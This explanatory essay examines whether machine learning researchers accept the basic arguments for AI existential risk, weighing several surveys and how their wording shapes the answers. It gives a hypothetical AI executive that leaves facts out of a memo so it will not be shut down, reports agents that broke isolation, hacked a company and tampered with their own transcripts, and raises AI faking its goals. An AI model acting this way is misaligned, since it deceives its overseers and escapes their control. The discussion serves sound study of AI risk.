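# Do machine learning researchers find the basic arguments for AI risk obvious?

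## The basic arguments and what it means to call them obvious

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which engineers fit programs to data instead of writing every rule by hand. Nearly all of today's artificial intelligence (AI) is built this way. For decades, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that AI systems far more capable than people could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future.

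The case for AI risk rests mostly on three short arguments. The alignment argument is that highly capable systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones.

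Experts draw very different conclusions from this material. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites one researcher who puts the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99% and another who puts it at effectively zero.

### The alignment argument

Engineers who want a system to do something have to give it an objective, a quantity that its training or planning pushes upward. The argument runs from there:

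1. The objective captures only part of what the designers want.
2. A more capable system can bring about more outcomes, including some that score well on the objective and badly on everything the designers left out.
3. A system that pushes hard on the objective will tend to find those outcomes.
4. If the system has enough influence over things people care about, the result does serious harm.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts the argument briefly, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) presented a summary of his argument to the researchers they surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

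Vael Gates, who interviewed around 100 AI researchers in early 2022, preferred to make the argument with a story. In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), the transcript of one interview, Gates asks a computational neuroscientist to picture an AI chief executive whose owner tells it to maximize profit without running out of money, exploiting people or causing side effects. Profit is easy to write as a formula, but nobody knows how to write "don't exploit people" as one.

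The claim has two parts, and the first is easier to accept. Any programmer will grant that a complicated system will fail to do *exactly* what its makers intended. The second part is that this failure is dangerous, which depends on how far the system departs from their intentions, how much power it has and whether anyone can correct it in time.

### Instrumental convergence

In Gates's example, a safety rule requires the AI chief executive to get human approval for its big plans, based on a one-page memo. The system has far more information than fits on a page, so it has to choose what to include. It can also predict that certain facts would lead the readers to shut it off, which would stop it from earning a profit. The memo that best serves its goal therefore leaves out those facts.

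Nobody programmed this system to value its own survival. The memo would still be short if the goal were delivering parcels or curing patients instead of making a profit, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system pursuing it keeps running. Money, computing power and energy are useful for almost any goal too. Two agents can therefore come into conflict even when their goals are compatible. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if either project could fail for lack of energy, the two would compete for it.

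The story requires a system that plans several steps ahead, predicts how people will react and has nothing in its objective that penalizes concealment. The neuroscientist addressed the last condition, telling Gates that everything depends on the objective one selects. That is a fair reply, but it leads back to the alignment argument, because designers would also have to specify a rule against misleading people correctly.

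*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent incident that looks uncomfortably like the memo. OpenAI set roughly 1,200 internal agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the rest. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The incident fits the argument, because access and concealment were useful for finishing the tests, but it does not show that the agents would have resisted being switched off.

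### Recursive self-improvement

The British statistician I. J. Good gave an early version of one of the basic arguments in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He suggested that once people had built a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they should be able to build one with that of a human baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a little more money. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science at that point, meaning far faster progress than any science had ever seen. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

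The better-known statement is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

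Good's "unquestionably" depends on an unstated assumption that the design step can be repeated, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The first system must build a second, the second must build a third, and each must be better at AI research than the one before. Even then, the gains could shrink with every round. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include loops that fizzle out and loops in which people still do almost all the work. In that sense, it is already happening, since Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most new code at the companies that develop AI. An intelligence explosion, which would compress years of advances into months or less, is a much stronger claim. It depends on whether the growing automated workforce can overcome diminishing returns and other bottlenecks.

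Good raised doubts that enthusiasts tend to skip. In 1962 he noted that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better replacement for itself. In that case, instrumental convergence would work against an intelligence explosion. Good's remedy was to let the machine improve itself instead. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it probably did not.

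The argument so far does not imply that the outcome would be bad. Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He famously wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The case for danger comes from combining the loop with the alignment argument, because the faster systems improve, the less time people have to notice that one of them is pursuing the wrong thing.

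### What else the full conclusion needs

Someone could accept all three arguments and still not expect a catastrophe. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts who led the large survey that used Russell's argument, examined this gap in her 2022 essay. She reconstructed what she took to be the basic case from many conversations with people worried about AI, then listed the steps she thought were missing. She acknowledged that others might already have supplied some of them.

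Grace's reconstruction begins with reasons to expect goal-directed systems. Companies will want systems that can take an objective and work out how to achieve it, training may produce such systems by accident, and a system with inconsistent preferences may have reason to make them consistent. She sees a gap in this argument because "goal-directed" covers very different things. A utility maximizer, which always takes whatever action scores best by one fixed measure of outcomes, would have an interest in controlling nearly everything. A machine built from a huge number of if-then reflexes might keep a house tidy for years without ever looking for a new way to tidy it. If maximizers are hard to use without causing serious damage, buyers may prefer something closer to the reflex-based machine.

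Grace sketched a future, now partly out of date, in which demand was mostly for systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without pursuing a goal. Leading AI companies now delegate core research tasks to teams of AI systems, according to Chan and colleagues, so demand for agents has not stayed low. But Grace's distinction between agents and maximizers still holds, because an agent that can finish a long programming task need not be a maximizer.

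The next premise is that the goals of these systems would be about as bad for people as an empty universe. Nobody has a reliable way to give a system a specific goal, and training may instill a different goal from the one intended. Grace replies that human values already differ from person to person, so "human values" covers a range, and a goal slightly different from the intended one might still fall within it. She compares values to faces, which look badly wrong without a nose, yet image generators trained on many faces almost never leave the nose out. But she raises a serious exception. A system that understood its situation could pretend to have the intended goal while holding an entirely different one, and in that case more accurate imitation would not be reassuring. She adds that a dangerous goal also has to be long-term. A player who cares only about winning the current timed chess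 game has no use for a plan to gather resources over decades.

Finally, the systems must be able to prevail over humanity, either quickly or by slowly accumulating power. Grace thinks the usual story overstates the importance of individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean, because the American draws on the stored knowledge and coordination of millions of people. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. She therefore would not expect a somewhat superhuman system to outdo a whole society. She acknowledges that this objection weakens as the number of systems grows, and that AI labor equal to a million present-day civilizations probably could take over. She also finds it unclear whether taking over the world would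 be worth the effort for most goals, or whether the self-improvement loop would be quick.

Grace then repeats the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals, those goals differ from human goals, and corporations can do things that no individual can. Yet few people think corporations will end humanity. There may be good reasons for the difference, for instance that corporations are made of people, who can restrain them. If so, she says, the argument about AI should include those reasons, which the current version leaves out.

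She concluded that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", but she could not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. These views are consistent because the probabilities of the argument's steps multiply. If each of the three steps is 70% likely, assuming the earlier ones are true, the conclusion is only about 34% likely.

### Five meanings of "obvious"

A claim that researchers find these arguments obvious could mean any of the following:

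- **Familiarity:** the researcher had met the argument, or its technical name, before anyone asked.
- **Acceptance:** the researcher judges the argument valid once someone has explained it.
- **Likelihood:** the researcher thinks the bad outcome will probably happen.
- **Priority:** the researcher ranks the risk above other risks or other research problems.
- **Action:** the researcher has changed what they work on, or done something else about it.

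Suppose a researcher called Marta trains models to read chest X-rays. She has never come across the phrase "instrumental convergence", but when a colleague tells her the story of the memo, she agrees at once that of course the system would leave that out. She puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 3%, because she expects testing to catch most problems. She still thinks it is the most important problem in her field, since a 3% chance of everyone dying is enormous. She keeps working on X-rays, which is the work her grant funds.

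So the arguments are obvious to Marta in two of the five senses. A researcher who tested her vocabulary would classify her as uninformed, while an interviewer would count her as a supporter. Someone who read only her publications would see no sign of concern.

The neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* had not heard of AI alignment but "completely" agreed with the alignment argument. However, part of the neuroscientist's reason was that a society could never agree on one objective for an AI system, which is a different worry from whether designers can convey an objective they have already chosen. The neuroscientist also thought climate change, pandemics and nuclear war were much more likely than AI to cause collapse, and described work on long-term AI risk as "something to get to eventually".

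The better studies separate some of these questions. Field asked respondents how well they knew several terms, from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well", and separately how far they agreed with nine statements about AI risk. Grace and colleagues asked whether Russell's argument points at an important problem, and then how valuable it is to work on that problem today compared with other problems in AI. Many respondents who said the problem was important did not rate working on it as more valuable than other work.

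The wording of the argument matters as much as the wording of the question. The same survey presented the intelligence explosion as two claims. The first was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. The second was that within five years this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster. The first claim is close to common sense and the second is a numerical forecast, but respondents had to give a single answer for both.

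### Who counts as a machine learning researcher

There is no register of machine learning researchers, so people who study their opinions usually survey those who publish. Grace and colleagues contacted people who had published in the previous year at five leading conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 of them, 15% of those contacted, took part. This group covers a wide range of the field, including people whose daily work never touches AI risk. Other surveys contact people who post papers on arXiv, an open archive that does not require peer review, so they also include people whose work no conference has accepted.

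Field's 111 respondents came from a more mixed pool. Most of the 1,090 people he emailed were authors at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, but he also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts and members of an AI safety fellowship. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the respondents. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, academics averaged 3.27, and the whole sample averaged 3.13. A sample with equal numbers of safety researchers and academics would have averaged about 2.4 if each group's average answer had stayed the same.

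Staff at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, are harder to reach. They may know things that others don't because they can see systems before release, and they have chosen to work for companies that are trying to build very powerful AI. Either fact could shape their answers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. The academics were more skeptical of explosive growth. But five of the nine were doctoral students, while everyone in the two company groups was a research scientist, so seniority may account for some of the gap.

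Recruitment can also select for people who already know the arguments. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching the literature for phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement", and ten more through personal contacts and recommendations, including requests for people who might have "thought deeply about this". Interviews with such people are a good way to learn how informed researchers reason about recursive self-improvement, but they reveal little about how many of their colleagues have heard of it.

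## Surveys of AI researchers and how the question changes the answer

A survey's results depend on who is asked, and can depend just as much on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of conference authors, half of those asked put the probability that AI causes human extinction, or something comparably bad, at 5% or more. In a 2024 survey of people who post papers on arXiv, 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. Both results could be true of the same people, since someone can see a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about another risk.

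### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace's organization, AI Impacts, first surveyed machine learning authors in 2016, when 352 of the 1,634 people it contacted replied. It repeated the survey in 2022 with 738 participants from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and again in October 2023 with 2,778 participants from six venues. Most of the questions stayed the same. In 2023, respondents from the four new venues gave similar answers to those from NeurIPS and ICML, so adding venues probably did not cause the changes between surveys.

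AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes how the largest wave worked. The team found email addresses for 20,066 authors. It tried the survey on two random groups of 1,003 people and offered payment to only one of them. After comparing the response rates, it decided to offer everyone $50. About 1,600 addresses didn't work, and the 15% response rate excludes them.

The team also randomly assigned respondents different versions of some questions, so large differences between the groups' answers are probably due to the wording. In the clearest case, some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. But the combined forecasts in 2023 gave a 50% chance by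 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

The gap was about as large in 2016, with 2062 for tasks and 2139 for occupations. The blog Slate Star Codex concluded that it was hard to say AI experts had a strong opinion on the matter. That seems right about the dates, and it is a reason to be cautious about any other number respondents had to produce on the spot.

AI Impacts has also run a 2024 wave of its survey. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". People were still waiting for them in March 2026, including the creator of *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a Manifold prediction market that depends on the result.

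### Four ways to ask about extinction

In 2023 AI Impacts asked about the worst outcomes in four ways. Three questions concerned human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. In the fourth, respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence (AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people) would exist at some point, then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

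| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run outcome is extremely bad, "e.g. human extinction", assuming high-level machine intelligence | 5% | 9% |

A few high answers can pull the mean well above the median, which is the middle answer. Suppose eleven researchers answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 50% and 70%. The median is 5%, but the mean is about 16% because the three highest answers make up about four fifths of the total. Similarly, among the 1,321 people who answered the question in the top row, half said 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27% to bring the overall mean up to 16.2%. Many of them consider the risk small and a substantial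 minority consider it very large, so neither 5% nor 16% describes the group's views well.

The median answer to the question about control was twice as high as the median answer to the general question, even though it described a narrower event, which cannot be more probable. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. A terrorist group might also use AI to design a virus, for example. No individual contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two versions, but they were assigned to the groups at random. Naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

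The question with five outcomes produced an odd result in the opposite direction. Respondents had to assume that very powerful AI would exist, which ought to make an AI catastrophe more likely, but they gave the lowest mean of the four, plausibly because they also had to think about good outcomes. On average they put 52% on the two good outcomes and 27% on the two bad ones.

The median probability given to the worst of the five outcomes was 5% in 2016, according to Slate Star Codex, and still 5% in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023). The median for the best outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2023. The steady 5% may be weak evidence that opinion was stable, because a researcher who thinks the worst outcome is unlikely but possible can write down a round number like 5% without considering whether 3% or 8% would be better.

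### How researchers judged Russell's argument

AI Impacts also asked respondents whether Russell's argument, as summarized in the survey item, "points at an important problem". Because this question asks them to judge an argument, it is closer to asking whether they find the basic case for AI risk obvious.

Russell is concerned that machines will become very good at making decisions, whether or not they are conscious. His summary combines the alignment argument with instrumental convergence, so respondents who accepted only one of them could not say so.

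Russell supports the alignment argument with a point about optimization. He says that a system whose objective depends on only *k* of the *n* variables it can set will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. For example, a hospital might have 100 staff hours a day to divide between treatment (*t*) and cleaning (*c*), and a scheduling program whose objective is to treat as many patients as possible. Since *t* + *c* = 100 and the objective rises with *t* alone, the best schedule by that objective is *t* = 100 and *c* = 0. Russell is right to say "often" because this happens only when cleaning uses hours that could go to treatment. If the hospital paid for cleaning from a separate budget, cutting it would not increase the number of patients treated.

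Slate Star Codex gives the 2016 answers and AI Impacts gives those from 2023, when 1,322 people responded.

| Does the argument point at an important problem? | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 11% | 5% |
| No, not an important problem | 19% | 9% |
| Yes, moderately important | 31% | 32% |
| Yes, very important | 34% | 41% |
| Yes, among the most important in the field | 5% | 13% |

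The share of respondents who said yes in some form rose from 70% in 2016 to 86% in 2023, and the share who chose one of the two strongest yes answers rose from 39% to 54%. Only 5% in 2023 said the problem was not real. These results are the best survey evidence that the alignment argument has become respectable among people who publish in machine learning.

However, it was easy to answer yes to this question, because three of the five available answers are versions of yes and respondents judged whether the argument "points at" a problem, not whether its conclusion is true. Engineers already have everyday trouble with objectives that leave something out. A researcher who has watched a simulated robot score well without doing its task could answer "very important" without expecting any AI system to resist being switched off. So 86% probably overestimates the share of researchers who accept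 Russell's whole argument.

Respondents also compared the value of working on this problem today with that of working on other problems in AI. In 2016, 63% rated it less valuable or much less valuable, and about 8% rated it more valuable. In 2023, about 30% rated it less valuable, about as many rated it more valuable, and 39% rated it equally valuable. Opinion about whether to work on the problem now changed more than opinion about whether the problem was important.

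Slate Star Codex offered two explanations for the 2016 pattern. The charitable one was that researchers thought goal alignment could become a major problem but saw little point in working on it yet. The less flattering one was that they were like people who agree that they should give their spare money to the poor but don't, because it would be a lot of work and make them look weird. The 2023 answers fit the charitable explanation better. AI had advanced a great deal since 2016, and many more researchers thought the work was worth doing now, as one would expect if timing had been the main obstacle. But the survey only measured what researchers said about the work, and it is much easier to call a problem valuable than to change fields to work on it.

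The share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research in general more or much more priority also grew, from 47% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. AI Impacts counted research on long-term existential risk as safety research, but also work on making models easier to interpret, reducing bias and maximizing the public benefits of AI, so someone who worried only about biased hiring software could sincerely ask for much more of it.

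Researchers' acceptance of Russell's argument does not show what they worry about most. In the same survey, 1,345 participants in 2023 rated their concern about 11 scenarios over the next thirty years. The five that most often drew substantial or extreme concern were the spread of false information (86%), manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%), and worsening inequality (71%). These scenarios involve what people do with AI or what it does to society, and none requires an AI system with goals of its own.

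### What researchers thought worried people misunderstood

In 2016 AI Impacts asked some survey respondents to rate how far concerns about future AI risk come from misunderstandings of AI research. Grace (2017), in *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?*, reports that 118 people answered, and most thought misunderstandings played a large part. Another question invited them to name the most important misunderstandings, and 74 did.

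Grace grouped and paraphrased their replies. She thought the first three groups amounted to one view, roughly that human-level AI must be extremely far away. In this view, AI looks impressive in a handful of examples, but those examples are a large share of everything it can do, and it often fails on slight variations of them. People have to specify every problem very precisely. Nobody knows how to build general AI, and even building a system that could live successfully as a rat in the world seems wildly ambitious. Other replies concerned unemployment, surprising events, and AI ruling over people or fighting them.

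The main complaint was about capability and timing, so it doesn't address the alignment argument, which concerns what would happen *if* a system were highly capable. Grace suspected that the two sides were talking past each other. Her impression was that AI researchers often assume nobody should worry about a danger decades before it is likely to arrive, so they think anyone who is worried must expect dangerous AI soon. She still deferred to them on the state of the technology, and tentatively concluded that general AI was further away than she had thought.

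The question was also very broad. As Grace pointed out, "people's concerns" could mean Russell's point about variables missing from an objective or newspaper stories about killer robots. Respondents who complained about misunderstandings may have been thinking only of the newspaper stories.

The replies are useful mostly as a record of why researchers were relaxed in 2016. Their description of the technology is out of date, because AI systems now write most of the new code at AI companies. A researcher who dismissed the risk in 2016 because AI could handle only narrow, well-specified problems would need a different reason today.

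### The University College London survey

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) objected to AI Impacts' approach of treating researchers as people with privileged access to the future and asking them to put a probability on extinction. They thought such questions reveal little about how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are, and don't let anyone frame the risks differently.

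They therefore asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" To find respondents, they collected 43,325 articles posted on arXiv in four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024, then invited 99,516 of the people who wrote them, chosen at random. The survey ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024, and respondents were unpaid. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. About 5% of those invited finished it, and the final analysis covered 4,260 people, or about 4% of those invited. Of these 4,260, 77% worked in universities or research organizations.

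The open question drew 3,718 replies. One researcher sorted an initial tenth into categories, and the team revised the scheme and then coded every reply by hand, giving each up to three of 51 codes. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk made up 3.4%, and alignment and control, a separate category, made up 4.0%.

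O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and worry mainly about how people will use it. Some replies support this directly, including one from a person who was not worried about a rogue superintelligence but was concerned about how people deploy much "more stupid" AI for their own benefit. Another 5.1% were worried about hype.

The 3% figure depends on how the coders divided related answers into categories. The disempowerment category (1.0%) included a reply about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable. The safety category (1.6%) included a reply that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, was approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety". Advanced AI was another category (2.0%). Adding these three categories to existential risk and to alignment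 and control gives 12%, but that is an upper limit, because one reply could have several codes and some of these replies had little to do with catastrophe.

Karanam, the team's main coder, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "our survey suggests not", but adds that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about alignment or control. She also found that the share worried about existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry.

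Respondents' worries varied with whether they expected AGI. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. People who doubted AGI were more likely to name hype (10% compared with 2%). The free-text replies of 2016 showed a similar pattern. People who don't expect highly capable AI are unlikely to have its risks as their main worry, even if they think the argument for those risks is valid.

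The survey also found that 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks. Those researchers could still have thought the risks were large. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, who found that 41% perceived both high risks and high benefits, compared with only 21% of the public.

### How 5% and 3% can describe the same group

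Imagine 100 researchers who answer both surveys. When someone asks for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment, they reply as follows:

- 40 people say 1%.
- 25 people say 5%.
- 20 people say 20%.
- 15 people say 70%.

Suppose 85 researchers put the probability of an AI disaster at 20% or less and another 15 put it at 70%, with an overall median of 5% and a mean of about 16%, close to the AI Impacts result. Someone then asks them what one thing worries them most. The 85 name harms they regard as almost certain or already under way, such as fraud, misinformation and lost jobs. Of the 15, three write "extinction", four write that nobody knows how to control these systems, and eight name whatever they expect to start the disaster, such as reckless companies or an arms race. Someone sorting the replies into categories would record 3% for existential risk and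 4% for alignment and control.

This group's answers are consistent, and nobody has changed their mind or misunderstood a question. For the probability question, respondents estimate the size of one risk on its own, but for the open question they can give only one worry, and with around 50 categories almost every category gets a small share. Only 7% of respondents in the UCL survey named jobs, but that doesn't mean the other 93% are unconcerned about unemployment.

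The 25 people who say 5% may be inconsistent, since a 5% chance of human extinction is, by almost any reckoning, far worse than a certainty of more online fraud. But people do not usually worry in proportion to probability times harm, and they may give little weight to a number they have just made up for a survey. The UCL result is good evidence that existential risk is rarely the first thing researchers think of, and only weak evidence about whether they accept the arguments for it, since O'Donovan and colleagues did not present any.

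### Objections to the AI Impacts surveys

Some researchers refused to answer the AI Impacts survey because they objected to its questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 people invited in 2023 and declined after reading the questions. He said many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will eventually exist, which not every researcher believes. For those questions, he said, almost any result could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully, and thought that funders should pay for research to properly assess each risk and benefit.

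Dietterich is right that the five-outcome question makes this assumption, but the other three extinction questions and the Russell item do not. The five-outcome question also produced the lowest mean of the four, so the assumption can't explain the alarming results. His doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer, and the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations supports it.

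Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. But more detail might not have lowered the estimates, since the control question came closer to naming a mechanism than the general question did, and its respondents gave higher probabilities.

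Grace told Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She did not think this question should displace every other one. The magazine noted that AI Impacts had received money from organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI causing extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people assume.

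Her reply reasonably defends asking about extinction, but people who dislike such questions may still stay away, as Dietterich did. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was also invited but ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that most respondents would be junior people with fewer emails to answer. She also objected that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences, whose authors might well have ranked the risks differently.

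In AI Impacts' data, authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, so Mitchell was right about the direction of the effect. But 59.0% of the highly cited researchers who took part gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, close to the 57.8% among all participants. The share was lower, at 48.0%, among people who had worked in their field for 20 years or more. Around 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey.

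These checks do not show whether skeptics were less likely to start the survey. Of every 100 people who answered the Russell item, 86 said yes and 14 said no. If skeptics were half as likely as others to respond, each should count twice, and the corrected yes share is 86 out of 114, or 75%. If they were a fifth as likely, it is 86 out of 156, or 55%. Yes would lose its majority only if skeptics were less than about a sixth as likely to respond, which is hard to believe.

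The finding that most conference authors see a real problem in Russell's argument would hold even if skeptics were much less likely to respond to the survey, but the median estimate of a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome depends much more on who responded. If people who put the chance below 5% were half as likely to respond as the others, the share of researchers at 5% or more would drop from 58% to about 41%, and the median would fall below 5%. If they were about three quarters as likely, the share would drop to half, and any larger difference would push the median below 5%.

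The UCL survey has the same weakness, with a lower response rate and no payment to attract people who find the subject dull. O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection. The direction of the bias is unclear, but an unpaid survey about responsibility and public attitudes might appeal most to researchers who already think about AI's effects on society.

### Smaller panels of experts

Two panels from the past year produced much higher numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. Assuming that governments and companies add no new precautions, they gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance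 of catastrophic harm. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design and copying themselves. For misalignment, the experts gave 9% if governments and companies take practical, cost-effective measures, down from about 17% without them.

These experts gave much higher estimates than the conference authors, whose median was 5% even with no time limit, but their definition of "catastrophic" was much milder. It included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses (which a single bad hurricane can cause), or severe damage to something intangible, such as democratic norms. Even the estimate for false information was 12.8% on this definition. The team compared its results with forecasting tournaments that used stricter definitions, one of which required 800 million deaths. Those tournaments gave estimates of 0.01%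 to 0.35% by 2030.

Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%, and power centralization came next with 23.5%. As in the UCL survey, answers varied widely when experts had to choose among risks, even among people who had given many of those risks a sizable chance of catastrophe. Unlike the AI Impacts sample, the panel included many specialists in policy, law and governance, so its figures are weak evidence of what machine learning researchers in particular think.

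The people on the other panel attended a February 2026 summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety. Of those who answered a poll there, 59 let the organizers publish their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among conference authors. The question didn't mention AI, so it also covered nuclear war and engineered pandemics, although this group would mostly have had AI in mind.

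The respondents had already decided that existential risk deserved their time, and the organizers acknowledged that this would push the figures up. People's opinions and career choices influence each other, so the poll cannot show whether studying the arguments makes people more worried or worried people choose to study them. An older survey by Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller, which Slate Star Codex compares with the 2016 results, shows a similar effect. It included people from conferences on the philosophy of AI and on artificial general intelligence. The full sample put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 18%, while the subgroup drawn from a list of the top 100 AI researchers put it at 8%.

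"Disempowerment" also meant different things to different people at the summit. One put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not be bad in itself. Another said that a future without humans as they are today wouldn't count as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The AI Impacts questions combine extinction and disempowerment too, so it is impossible to tell how much of the total respondents assigned to each.

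The summit poll also measured priority separately from likelihood. When asked how the community working on existential risk should shift its resources, attendees leaned slightly toward putting fewer into takeover by misaligned AI, while about 73% wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power. They may still have accepted the alignment argument but thought the problem already received a large share of the available effort.

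### Whether to slow down

In 2023, AI Impacts also asked a question closer to what should be done about AI. It asked 675 researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% preferred a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. AI Impacts told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, which removed the usual objection that slowing down would let a competitor pull ahead. In the same survey, 86% saw an important problem in Russell's argument, but there was no majority for slowing down.

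The UCL team instead asked whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Around 40% of researchers disagreed and 29% agreed (Tech Brew, 2025). These answers sound more cautious than the AI Impacts ones, but someone who is happy with the current pace could easily object to "as quickly as possible". Researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to want fast development, even though they were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as a worry.

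By November 2026, a new survey had reportedly found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). If the surveyors asked a similar group a similar question, this would be a large change from the 35% of 2023. But the 2023 respondents were choosing a speed for all AI progress and had no option to stop it, while "frontier" development covers only the most capable systems. A researcher could want a slower race between a few large companies and faster progress everywhere else. A sample with more safety researchers could also produce a majority without anyone having changed their mind. Without a comparable sample and question, the new figure is weak evidence of a trend.

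## Tests of whether researchers know the arguments

AI Impacts showed its respondents a summary of Russell's argument before asking what they thought of it, so their answers don't show whether they already knew it. Severin Field's 2025 survey comes closer to testing this. Field asked researchers about their beliefs and their knowledge of AI safety vocabulary, and also tested whether a short reading changed their minds.

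Many of the researchers did not know the vocabulary, and those who didn't tended to be less worried. He suggested that some skepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity with research than disagreement with its premises". If so, the arguments might seem obvious to most researchers who learned them. But several other explanations fit his data about as well.

### Eight terms

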